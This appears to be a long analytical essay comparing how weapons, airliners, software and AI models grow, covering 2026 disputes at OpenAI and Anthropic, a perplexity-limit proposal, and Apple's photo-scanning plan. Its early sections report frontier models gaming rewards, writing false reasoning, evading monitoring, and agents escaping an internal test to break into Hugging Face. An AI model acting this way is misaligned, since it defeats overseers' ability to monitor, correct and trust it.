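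Anthropic also had an unreleased model, "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, but its case differed from that of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said it routinely trained experimental versions it did not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The fact that a model was not released is therefore weak evidence that anyone objected to it.

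OpenAI's models kept improving despite its pauses. On 28 August the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after holding back its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. That suggests some restrictions lasted well beyond 1 October.

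### Doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale, and that researchers had not yet found a reliable way to control them. Some employees thought they could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models completely.

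According to the sources, more capable models are better at earning rewards in reinforcement learning without doing what the testers intended. The sources also said that the most advanced models showed less of their reasoning, and that the reasoning they wrote was sometimes false. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

This report is serious evidence of a dispute, but it is a poor guide to how many people are on each side. The sources were anonymous, and journalists look for people with something to tell. Two dozen people is also few compared with the 14,000 or more employees implied by Wang's estimate. The claim about false reasoning is more worrying than anything in Astra's system card, but outsiders can't test it because they can't use the models. The general claim that the newest models are harder to monitor is easier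 to believe, because OpenAI has published similar findings about Astra.

Some employees suggested, as a compromise, that the companies use future frontier models only internally. Business Today describes another compromise: giving businesses and scientists limited access through specialised products. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

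The Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic on this point. One of the models involved was unreleased, and the agents escaped during an internal test. Keeping that model from the public would have prevented customers from misusing it but would not have prevented the break-in. People who want to prevent such escapes have to argue about training and testing as well as release, so Anthropic's answer can also support the employees who want training to stop.

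Stopping would mean giving up some research results. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just used an unreleased research version of Claude to help produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Two communities that check proofs by computer said they had verified it, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which adds that the proof does not show whether the model is safe for other uses. Results like this one would still be possible under the approach of employees who would keep such a model inside the company, but not under that of employees who would never have trained it.

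Both companies said their safety measures might slow releases. OpenAI announced on 18 November that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, and four days later Pachocki proposed common limits for the whole industry. But neither company had decided to stop releasing frontier models. On 23 November, the day before the Axios report, OpenAI began adding a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT for everyday conversations.

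## What drives growth in weapons, aircraft, software and AI

Most of the people who enlarged these systems had a good reason to want the next addition, and others usually bore much of its cost. The reasons and the costs differ between fields:

| | Weapons | Airliners | Software | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for more | Armed services, legislators, contractors | Airlines, regulators, manufacturers with a rival | Users, buyers, programmers | Developers, investors, customers |
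| Who pays | Taxpayers | Manufacturers, airlines, passengers | Maintainers and users | Investors and customers, while the public bears some of the risk |
| When the cost appears | Years later, in development and production | In certification, training or accidents | In daily use and maintenance | In computing bills at once, in dangers later |
| Where people record growth | Reports to Congress | Certification documents | Proposals, release notes, code | System cards and benchmark scores |
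| Who gains by refusing | Taxpayers and competing programmes | Airlines that want low weight and little training | Maintainers and users with simple needs | The public, but also rivals if only one company refuses |

### Weapons

The US Navy ordered 51 frigates of one class between 1973 and 1984 and then no more frigates until 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Constellation (FFG-62) and FF(X) Class Frigate Programs* (2026). An officer with an idea for a frigate could have waited a whole career to propose it. When new programmes are this rare, it makes sense for everybody to ask for everything they want at once. The programming language Go, by contrast, has a new version about every six months, so a programmer who misses one can try again for the next.

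A programme also needs supporters. GAO's *A Rare Opportunity for Lasting Change* (1992), which drew on 15 years of audits, found that weapon programmes meet many needs besides military ones, including jobs, careers, budget shares and the services' reputations. The participants act rationally, because each sees their needs as aligned with the national interest. But GAO thought it unreasonable to expect sponsors to give realistic costs and risks when doing so could get their programme delayed or cancelled.

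Estimates can turn out too low even if everyone is honest. Suppose five proposed weapons would each cost $10 billion, and their sponsors estimate $8, $9, $10, $11 and $12 billion. If Congress approves the one with the lowest estimate, its cost will grow by 25 per cent even if no one adds a requirement.

According to DefenceTalk, researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, found that completed programmes cost an average of 46 per cent more than estimated at the start of development. RAND's *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* found no significant improvement in development costs over three decades, despite many attempts at reform.

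Once development starts, the contractor has little financial reason to resist additions. GAO's 2008 *Assessments of Selected Weapon Programs* explains that the government often reimburses the contractor's costs. Even under a fixed-price contract, the government pays for any changes it requests. The official who accepts a change may also have left before the government has to pay for it. In 39 programmes that had spent an average of 37 months in development, managers had stayed for an average of 17 months.

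Of the four fields, weapons have the best public records of growth. The Pentagon's Selected Acquisition Reports compare a programme's latest cost estimate with a baseline. But a programme can reset its baseline, and GAO found that 58 per cent of 43 programmes had done so at least once. The V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors, had done so ten times. If a programme resets its baseline after its estimated cost rises from $100 million to $150 million, and the estimate then reaches $180 million, the growth is 20 per cent against the new baseline but 80 per cent against the original.

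### The Constellation frigate

The Navy tried to avoid these problems with the Constellation class. It required bidders to start from an existing ship and planned to use no new technology. In April 2020 it chose a version of the FREMM, an Italian-French frigate, from a team led by the Wisconsin shipyard of the Italian company Fincantieri. The Navy planned to buy at least 20.

The Constellation-class design moved a long way from the FREMM. Naval News' *Constellation-class Frigate Program Cancelled, U.S. Navy Looking for Faster Procurement of Alternatives* (2025) describes a ship more than 20 feet longer, with different engines and weapons, and puts the added cost at over $1 billion. An unnamed source told USNI News that the two designs had once been about 85 per cent the same, but that this had fallen to less than 15 per cent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the estimated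 weight rose from about 7,300 or 7,400 tons to nearly 8,000 after the contract award, and delivery of the first ship slipped from July 2026 to April 2029.

In November 2025 the Navy announced that it would cancel four of the six ships it had ordered. It kept the other two under review. The first of these was about 12 per cent complete.

It is not clear who wanted all the changes. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Cuts Constellation-Class Frigate, But Pledges Support for FMG* refers to reports that the Navy instigated extensive changes. But in 2021 the Navy said that Fincantieri had proposed the main differences before it won the contract. Both could be true, since a bidder offers what it thinks the customer wants. Congress also used spending laws to require American-made pumps, cranes and propellers, among other parts, and American engines from the eleventh ship at the latest. These rules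 helped domestic suppliers but gave the builder more reasons to depart from a European design.

John Phelan, the secretary of the Navy, said that the frigate cost 80 per cent as much as a destroyer and had 60 per cent of its capability. On his figures, a given amount of capability cost a third more in a frigate (0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33). That is a good argument for buying destroyers if the Navy needs firepower in one place, but a weaker one if it needs ships in many places, because a destroyer can't escort two convoys at once.

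Observers drew opposite lessons from the Constellation. FPRI's *Want of Frigates* (2025) recommends buying another existing design and stopping the Navy from changing it more than necessary. A former head of Navy acquisition concluded that it is sometimes better to design a new ship. Changed requirements were only part of the problem. The shipyard also started building before the design was stable, and construction then stalled.

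The Maritime Executive reported that the builder, Fincantieri, also expected to benefit from the cancellation by receiving new government orders in exchange for the lost frigates. The Navy, which had no frigates in service, now plans to base its next class on a Coast Guard cutter.

### Do changed requirements cause cost growth?

GAO surveyed 46 weapons programmes for its 2008 assessment, and the responses showed that requirements had changed in 63 per cent of them since development began. Average development costs had risen 72 per cent over the first estimates in programmes with changed requirements and 11 per cent in the rest.

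People who oppose additions often find these figures useful, but the figures do not isolate the effect of additions, because GAO also counted reductions and postponements as changes. GAO left out the C-130J aircraft because its cost growth was so extreme. Including it would have raised the average for programmes with changes from 72 to 210 per cent. If these are simple averages over about 29 programmes (63 per cent of 46), the C-130J's development cost must have grown by roughly 4,000 per cent.

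More importantly, the difference does not prove that the changes caused the extra cost, because a programme may change its requirements when it is already in trouble. An Air Force study quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how this happens: a technical problem takes more time and money to solve, and officials then change the requirement because they think fixing the problem would be too expensive.

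Size, complexity and immature technology can also cause both changes and cost growth. RAND's *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* found that six programmes with extreme cost growth tended to be much larger and more complex than four with low growth. GAO's assessment found that development costs grew by 44 per cent more in programmes that began with immature technology.

Programme length alone could produce a similar pattern. Suppose every programme has a 10 per cent chance of changing its requirements each year, and costs grow 5 per cent a year for unrelated reasons. A three-year programme has a 27 per cent chance of at least one change, and its cost grows by 16 per cent. For a 12-year programme, the figures are 72 per cent and 80 per cent. Programmes with changes would then have much higher average cost growth, even though the changes added nothing to costs.

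A better method is to go through each programme's records and assign its cost growth to particular causes. In *Sources of weapon system cost growth* (Bolten, 2008), RAND researchers did this for 35 mature programmes. They attributed more than two-thirds of cost growth to government decisions, with these as the largest items:

- changes in the quantity ordered, 22 per cent;
- requirements growth, 13 per cent;
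- schedule changes, 9 per cent.

Errors in cost estimation accounted for another 10 per cent. It is unclear from the study's abstract whether these figures are shares of the growth or percentages of the original estimate, but either way, requirements growth was a substantial cause, though not the largest.

Cutting an order can raise the average cost per unit, which people may mistake for the result of added features. The Air Force planned to buy 132 B-2 bombers and bought 21. Suppose developing such an aircraft costs $20 billion and building each one costs another $500 million (invented figures). The average cost is about $650 million for 132 aircraft and $1.45 billion for 21, even though the design is the same.

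GAO's 72 per cent is therefore best read as a warning sign. Even if changed requirements had caused all the extra cost, that would not show the changes were mistakes, because the enemy or the mission may have changed too. A programme that refuses every change might finish on time and within budget but deliver a weapon that is no longer needed.

### Airliners

Airlines have more reason than armed services to refuse additions. Extra weight adds to their fuel costs on every flight, and their contracts with manufacturers usually guarantee the aircraft's performance. Extra training is also expensive, which is why Boeing promised to minimise it on the 737 MAX.

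Airliners gain functions partly because a manufacturer with a strong rival may modify an old design, as Boeing did, and then need new functions to compensate for the changes. The Pentagon usually notices the effects of growth in its budget, but an airline may not notice them until there is an accident. Certification documents are supposed to record the growth, but they are only useful if someone updates them when a function is given more control over the aircraft.

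### Software

A software company can copy a finished feature to a million customers at almost no cost. The people who want the feature notice it at once, while everyone else gets a slightly longer menu or manual, so no single addition gives most users much reason to complain.

Customers also tend to choose a product before they have used it. In *Feature Fatigue*, Thompson, Hamilton and Rust (2005) tested how this affects customers' choices by offering people three models of a digital player, with 7, 14 or 21 features. Participants expected the 21-feature model to be the hardest to use, but just over 60 per cent chose it. In another experiment, people building their own player from a list of 25 features picked about 20 on average.

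The researchers then let some participants use a player before choosing. The version with more features was preferred by 66 per cent of participants who had not used a player and 44 per cent of those who had. They concluded that a company which adds features to win first-time buyers will add too many, and may lose later sales when disappointed customers go elsewhere.

This is good evidence that buyers overestimate how much they will like extra features, but it does not show that simple products are best. After a short trial, 44 per cent still wanted the larger set of features. Some of the others might have changed their minds once they had learned to use it. People who choose a product for an organisation may never use it themselves, so they may never discover their mistake.

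Engineers may also add too much because removing something doesn't occur to them. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reports eight experiments on this. In one, participants had to strengthen a Lego structure so that its roof, which rested on a single block at one corner, could hold a brick above a small figure. They could earn a dollar but had to pay 10 cents for each piece they added. The cheapest solution was to remove the corner block and let the roof rest on the layer below.

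Only 41 per cent of participants removed a piece, but 61 per cent did when the instructions mentioned that removing pieces was free. Both groups could remove pieces for free, so many in the first group who didn't had probably not considered it. In another experiment, participants had to make a pattern of coloured squares symmetrical with as few clicks as possible. They were more likely to overlook removal when they had to do a second task at the same time.

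The researchers also examined suggestions sent to a new university president, and only 11 per cent involved removing something. These suggestions are closer to real engineering than the Lego experiments, but they are harder to interpret, since a person may think of closing a department and keep quiet because its staff would object. The experiments still suggest that, as a simple precaution, anyone who reviews a proposed addition could ask what the team might remove instead.

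### Why AI capability is not an item on a list

A reviewer could have cut the high-resolution ground map from the F-16's equipment without changing much else on the aircraft. Much of an AI model's ability is not divided into separate features like this. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques for improving AI models are ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simpler process. That process is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code.

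He calls such a model a compressor because good predictions let a program store data in less space, by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token the model gives a probability of one half needs about 1 bit, while one with a probability of one eighth needs 3.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts. A tester takes text that the model has not seen in training and notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

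log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. For example, if a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI published its scores on its main test set, and the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as those scores fell. The middle column below converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual.

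| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects more transformative abilities |

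The small differences between these probabilities multiply over a passage. On average, a model at 0.76 gives a 100-token passage about 3.3 million times (e^(100 × 0.15)) the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

Nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which score. Pachocki says nobody knows which abilities will appear in the next range of scores either, and that "we may not be testing for them today". An employee who objected before training would therefore have had to object to the whole run, including its useful results.

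Developers still make many specific choices. OpenAI chose to reward ChatGPT for good user ratings, for example, and developers decide which tools a model may use. Employees can argue about those choices much as they would about a feature.

### How good a measure is perplexity?

Pachocki lists four weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes:

- Companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare.
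- A score does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements may bring larger gains in ability.

The third is the most serious for anyone who wants to limit capability. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. OpenAI's models improved greatly between the two releases, mostly through later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

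Differences in tokens also complicate comparisons. Suppose one company's tokens average 4 bytes and another's average 5, and their models score 0.8 and 0.9 per token on the same text, where lower is better. The second model predicts the text better despite its higher score per token, because it scores 0.18 per byte and the first scores 0.20. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested comparing companies by bits per byte for this reason. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison was fair only because Microsoft used the same tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data.

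Outsiders generally lack that access. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the test data came from OpenAI's internal code, and thezvi notes that OpenAI admits there was little of it. thezvi also questions whether lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics, since OpenAI was improving many things at the same time. GAO's comparison of weapon programmes has the same problem. Pachocki's thresholds are probably more useful as a record of what happened at OpenAI than as a forecast for other companies.

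### Rivalry and common limits

An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers. Suppose two companies each earn 3 (in invented units) if both hold back and 2 if both keep racing. If only one holds back, it earns 1 and its rival earns 4. Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn 2 instead of the 3 they would each earn if both held back.

The two leading AI companies were under strong commercial pressure in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026) reports that both companies published warnings about fast progress and filed confidentially to go public within two weeks around the start of June. Their latest private valuations were reportedly $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI, and investors who pay such prices expect revenue to grow quickly.

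Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5 in this period and advertised leading results on nearly every benchmark it had tested. Benchmarks encourage growth because they let customers compare companies on what their models can do, and a company gets no score for deciding not to train a model. Both companies offered programmers extra free use of their tools to win them over.

Under these conditions, executives may sincerely want to slow down but still not do it. In September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory could responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Anthropic told potential shareholders that its chief executive's call to pace frontier development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", thezvi reports.

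Pachocki proposes a common limit. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity, or past other measured thresholds, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They could then set another limit and milestone. In the example above, each company would hold back only while its rival did, so neither would have to accept earning 1.

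He thinks this is urgent because AI could help researchers find fundamental improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than it helps them with safety. He says OpenAI's progress on perplexity had already sped up sharply in 2026, mainly because of long-term research and investment in computing.

A company can measure perplexity during training, before it knows what the model can do, which would give a perplexity limit a practical advantage over a list of forbidden abilities. But rivals that agreed to such a limit would have to trust or check each other's figures, and the agreement would have to include every serious competitor. A company might also train its model to do badly on the agreed test data and well elsewhere.

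A cap on perplexity would not stop progress either. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares models of equal perplexity that anyone can download. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (likely range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, and companies would probably put more effort into other methods under a cap.

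Support for the proposal was still limited at the end of November. Sam Altman backed it, and Microsoft published its score. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki had not named a first limit or a date. Anthropic had not published comparable figures, but it had just sold shares to the public and was in a legally sensitive period until 14 December, so its silence is weak evidence that it opposed the proposal.

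### Where the comparison fails

The four fields overlap. MCAS was software in an airliner, and the Pentagon now buys general-purpose AI. Software includes both commercial products, whose makers need sales, and languages such as C++, which a committee develops in public. An experiment on people choosing a digital player is weak evidence about that committee's decisions.

The harms also differ in kind. GAO can add up dollars across dozens of weapons and argue about the average, but nobody can total the danger of a more capable AI model this way, because the worst outcomes have not happened and the companies hold most of the evidence. Overpaying for a frigate also harms taxpayers in a different way than an AI agent harms a bystander by breaking into their systems. The bystander was never a customer and had no part in the decision.

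Incentives explain why people ask for additions, but not whether those additions are good. The F-16's added missions suited the Air Force, but the aircraft's many buyers also used them and were willing to pay for them. By Phelan's figures, the Constellation's growth failed that test, though the same figures would favour the frigate more if the Navy valued having more ships.

When developers limit AI, the hardest losses to count are the abilities that the limit prevents. If developers had agreed in 2022 to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.95, they would have avoided some of the dangers of later models. They would also have stopped short of the score at which GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing, so researchers would not have had that written reasoning to monitor.

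## Which arguments were heard

People who wanted to stop an addition used seven main kinds of argument in these disputes. The arguments need different evidence and differ in who has the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is unclear. For example, a part's sponsor has the burden if a board rejects every part that the sponsor has not shown to be light enough, but a critic has it if engineers fit the part unless the critic shows that it is too heavy.

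| Argument against the addition | Evidence it needs | Who usually has the burden | Usual rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exceeds a measured budget, such as weight, power or memory | An agreed limit and a measurement | The sponsor, once a limit exists | The limit can change, or savings elsewhere will make up for it |
| It could cause an accident | A believable path from a fault to harm | The manufacturer in principle, often the critic in practice | The fault is rare, and people will cope with it |
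| It will interact badly with other parts | An example of a conflict | The critic | Most combinations are harmless |
| It departs from the system's purpose | A record of that purpose | The critic | Needs have changed |
| People will misuse it later | An easy route to the misuse, and somebody with a motive | The critic | Rules will prevent it, or somebody else will build it anyway |
| It makes the system harder to supervise | A comparison of before and after | The critic, though the developer has the data | Other safeguards are enough |
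| It will earn too little | A forecast of costs and revenue | The sponsor | The market will grow, or a rival will take it |

Arguments about a measured budget are the easiest to settle, because both sides can check the same number. But the people who want an addition may also control the limit. For example, the Air Force's own draft requirement for the F-16's acceleration was loose enough to allow extra equipment.

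It helps engineers who warn of a hazard to estimate how often the fault will occur. A failure that occurs once in a million flights will probably never happen to a particular pilot, but a fleet that makes ten million flights should expect about ten such failures. Experienced staff can therefore truthfully say they have never seen a problem that is still far too common. Boeing's employees also tended to raise their worries about MCAS as questions, so a colleague could end the discussion with a reassuring answer.

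When a committee considers additions one at a time, it is hard to argue that a feature will interact badly with others, because the critic has to find a specific conflict before anybody has built the feature. Stroustrup tried to shift this burden to the sponsors of C++ features by complaining that their papers hardly discussed such conflicts. In Go, the burden did fall on sponsors, because anyone who wanted a feature had to convince all three founders.

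An appeal to purpose works only while the people in charge accept that purpose. Croteau warned that adding ground attack would subvert the purpose of the F-16 programme, but the Air Force wanted a different aircraft and had the authority to decide. Google's employees got the company to write down limits on weapons work in 2018, but Google deleted them in 2025.

Critics who think a system is becoming harder to supervise often depend on its developer for evidence. Much of the case that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor came from OpenAI, which ran the tests and chose to publish the results.

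People can accept a commercial argument without agreeing about ethics. OpenAI's investors did not have to decide whether erotic chatbots harm people to conclude that the profit was not worth the risk. But commercial arguments can also defeat a safety feature, as when Boeing's managers rejected synthetic airspeed partly because of its cost. And the argument that a feature's profit does not justify its risk stops working if the expected profit rises enough.

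### How the arguments fared

| Case | Main arguments | Audience | Outcome | Did the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Weight, cost and purpose | Pentagon leaders and an Air Force committee | The Air Force added the missions | Yes on performance, mostly no on cost |
| 737 MAX | Hazards of a single sensor and repeated activation | Mostly colleagues at Boeing | Boeing kept the design | Yes, in two fatal crashes |
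| Languages: ALGOL 68 | Unsuitable for writing reliable programs, and too hard to define | The language's sponsors | They published it | Partly: few people used it, but the reasons are in dispute |
| Languages: C++ | Interacting features | The standards committee | It kept adding major features | Unclear |
| Languages: Go | Complexity | Three founders, each with a veto | They left many features out | Mixed: the maintainers later added generics |
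| Project Maven | Later misuse, and staying out of war | Google's executives | Google gave up the contract, then returned to military work | Partly |
| ChatGPT: April 2025 update | Testers' sense that the model was "off" | Managers at OpenAI | OpenAI released it and withdrew it within days | Yes |
| ChatGPT: erotic mode | Harm to users, weak age checks and low profit | OpenAI's executives | OpenAI shelved it | Nobody can tell |
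| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Loss of oversight, and too fast a pace | Executives and governments | Some pauses, but more capable models followed | Partly on monitoring, unsettled on the larger dangers |

Most objectors used several arguments at once, so it is hard to know which one persuaded anyone, but being right seems to have mattered less than reaching someone who could refuse the change. Boeing's employees identified the danger most precisely, but they mostly told colleagues who could not stop the redesign. Go's founders, by contrast, had vetoes, and OpenAI needed its investors' goodwill before a possible share sale.

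### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for known child sexual abuse material among the photos its American customers stored in iCloud, its online storage service. The plan is a good test of the argument that a capability will later be misused, because hardly anyone objected to its stated aim. *Apple will scan U.S. phones for child abuse images* (Ortutay and Bajak, 2021) reported that child protection groups applauded the plan, while some security researchers feared that governments would use it to watch their citizens.

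Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes how the matching would work:

1. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and other child-safety organisations would supply hashes of known abuse images. A hash is a number that software calculates from a file. Apple designed its version, NeuralHash, to give the same number to slightly cropped, resized or black-and-white copies of a picture.
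2. Apple would convert the hashes into a form that users could not read and store them on users' devices.
3. Before a photo went to iCloud, the device would compare its hash with the list. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection would hide the result from the user.
4. The device would upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher", which contained the result and a version of the image for reviewers.
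5. Apple could open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account had passed a set number of matches.
6. Employees would then look at the images. If they confirmed the match, Apple would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC.

Apple later said it would also check the images against a second, independent hash before any employee saw them, according to the blog Educated Guesswork.

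The minimum number of matches was enforced by threshold secret sharing, which divides a secret, such as a decryption key, into shares that are useless until somebody has enough of them. In a simple version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each share is a point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line and so reveal where it crosses. Using a curve that takes ten points to determine raises the threshold to ten.

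The threshold made it very unlikely that Apple would flag an innocent account by accident. Suppose one innocent photo in a million matches the list by chance (an invented rate) and a user has 10,000 photos. The average number of false matches, m, is 0.01, and for such a small m:

chance of k false matches ≈ mᵏ / k!

The chance of one false match is about 1 per cent, and the chance of ten is about 3 in 10²⁷. Real errors would not be fully independent, because people take many similar photos. But Apple promised only that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year, which leaves a large margin for related errors.

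Apple also published favourable reviews by cryptographers, including two that were both titled *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*. In one, Pinkas wrote that the system combined well-established and well-tested techniques. In the other, Bellare wrote that Apple had found a way to report offenders while keeping other photos private. Both considered whether the system could find the listed images without revealing anything else. Few critics disputed that it could. They were more worried about who would control the list.

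### What employees and outside experts said

Within about a week, Apple employees had posted more than 800 messages about the plan in an internal Slack channel, according to Reuters' *Apple's child protection features spark concern within its own ranks*. Many feared that repressive governments would use the feature to find other material for censorship or arrests. Some thought Apple was damaging its reputation for protecting privacy.

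The employees were divided. Most of the critics worked outside the main security and privacy roles, and some of the core security staff thought the plan was a reasonable response to pressure to act against illegal material. Others hoped it would lead to full encryption of iCloud for customers who wanted it.

Apple answered that it would refuse any government request to search for other material. Its critics could respond with Apple's own argument from 2016, when the company fought a court order to help the FBI get into a terrorism suspect's iPhone on the grounds that such a tool would inevitably be used on other phones for other reasons.

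Fourteen computer security experts made the most detailed technical case in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They examined client-side scanning, which searches files on the user's device instead of on a company's servers, and argued that a small change would be enough to widen the search. A company could add to the list of hashes it searched for, or send out an update that also scanned text, and only its policy prevented this. Governments had a motive to seek a wider search, since the European Union had already named terrorism and organised crime as targets alongside child abuse. Users would find it hard to notice the change because the list had to stay secret.

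The experts also described a way to corrupt the list without Apple's help. An attacker alters an abuse image until it has the same hash as an innocent picture, such as a photo of the Tiananmen protests, and gets the altered image onto the list. The scanner then flags people who have the protest photo. Apple's second hash and its human reviewers were a reasonable defence, because a reviewer would see only a protest. They would be much less useful against a government that could order Apple to change both the list and the reviewers' instructions.

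Abelson and colleagues did not show how likely such an order was. They pointed out that France and Germany had long required online services to remove Nazi material, and that the EU had extended this duty to terrorist material. This is some evidence that lists of forbidden content grow, although legislators made those additions openly. Abelson and colleagues also doubted that the plan would catch many offenders, since it covered only still images and most abuse material had been video for some years.

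### The withdrawal and its costs

On 3 September 2021, Apple postponed the plan. In a statement quoted in Fortune (2021), it credited feedback from "customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others" and did not mention employees. By then, researchers had published attacks on NeuralHash. In December 2022, Apple dropped the plan and said children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data", Gizmodo reported.

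Apple put more work into another feature, Communication Safety. According to CNN's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*, it blurs sexually explicit images in messages and warns children and their parents about them. The feature may help prevent new abuse, but it does not find known abuse images in storage.

Child-safety campaigners thought Apple had given up a good design. In August 2023 Sarah Gardner, who ran the Heat Initiative, wrote to Apple that the plan could have removed millions of abuse images and videos from iCloud. She also argued that detecting them protected the victims' privacy, which was a serious reply to the critics, who had mostly discussed the privacy of phone owners.

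Apple's answer to Gardner adopted much of its critics' case. Apple (2023) wrote that scanning for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", and that users could not be sure whether the tool was also searching for political or religious material. Its other reasons included the risks that data thieves would exploit the system and that innocent parents would be suspected over pictures of their babies. Apple had clearly heard the employees' main argument, but it may have heard it from outsiders.

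The decision also led to lawsuits. Maruf (2026) reports in *Apple allowed child sexual abuse materials on iCloud for years* that West Virginia sued Apple in February 2026, alleging that Apple filed 267 reports of abuse material in 2023 while Google filed 1.47 million. Google's figure is about 5,500 times larger. The companies run different services, so the figures do not measure how much material each one stores, but a gap this large suggests that Apple was looking much less hard. MacRumors' *Apple Sued by West Virginia for Allegedly Allowing CSAM Distribution Through iCloud* (2026) reports that a separate suit from 2024 sought $1.2 billion on behalf of up to 2,680 victims.

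In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed a proposed $32.8 billion class action against Apple, ruling that the company was protected by Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post (iClarified, *Apple Wins Dismissal of $32.8 Billion iCloud CSAM Lawsuit*, 2026). The West Virginia case went back to a state court the same month (Dickerson, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*, 2026). Neither ruling settles whether Apple was right to withdraw.

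Apple never launched the scanner, so nobody can check whether governments would have misused it. The critics had shown that misuse would be easy to carry out and hard to detect, and Apple had answered only with a promise. It was reasonable to expect more from Apple before it put the scanner on people's phones. But the critics' success also harmed abused children whose images remained in circulation, to an extent that is also hard to measure.

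### Research on speaking up at work

Several studies help explain why only some of these arguments reached managers. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also studying for business degrees, and 34 said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The most common reason for staying silent was fear of getting a label such as "troublemaker" (30 per cent), followed by fear of damaging relationships (27.5 per cent), the belief that speaking would change nothing (25 per cent) and fear of punishment (22.5 per cent).

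About a quarter of respondents said they could speak only to certain people or about certain issues. Most of these felt able to discuss particular tasks or projects but not wider questions about the organisation. If engineers feel the same way, they would find it easier to complain about a part's weight than to argue about what the company should be building. The sample was small, though, and 30 per cent of respondents worked in finance.

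Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. A single objection to a manager may therefore reflect the opinion of several people, and a lack of objections doesn't necessarily mean that everybody agrees.

Managers also tend to think less of people who challenge them. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, compared employees who tried to change accepted policies with employees who defended them. Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarises his three studies:

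- In data from 281 restaurants, employees who challenged policies more often received poor performance ratings.
- In an experiment, 45 business students and professionals acted as managers and read about an employee who either challenged or supported a policy. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less likely to accept the challenger's ideas.
- In 51 teams of four undergraduates who had to plan a bookshop's supplies, challengers again tended to get lower ratings and less support from their leaders.

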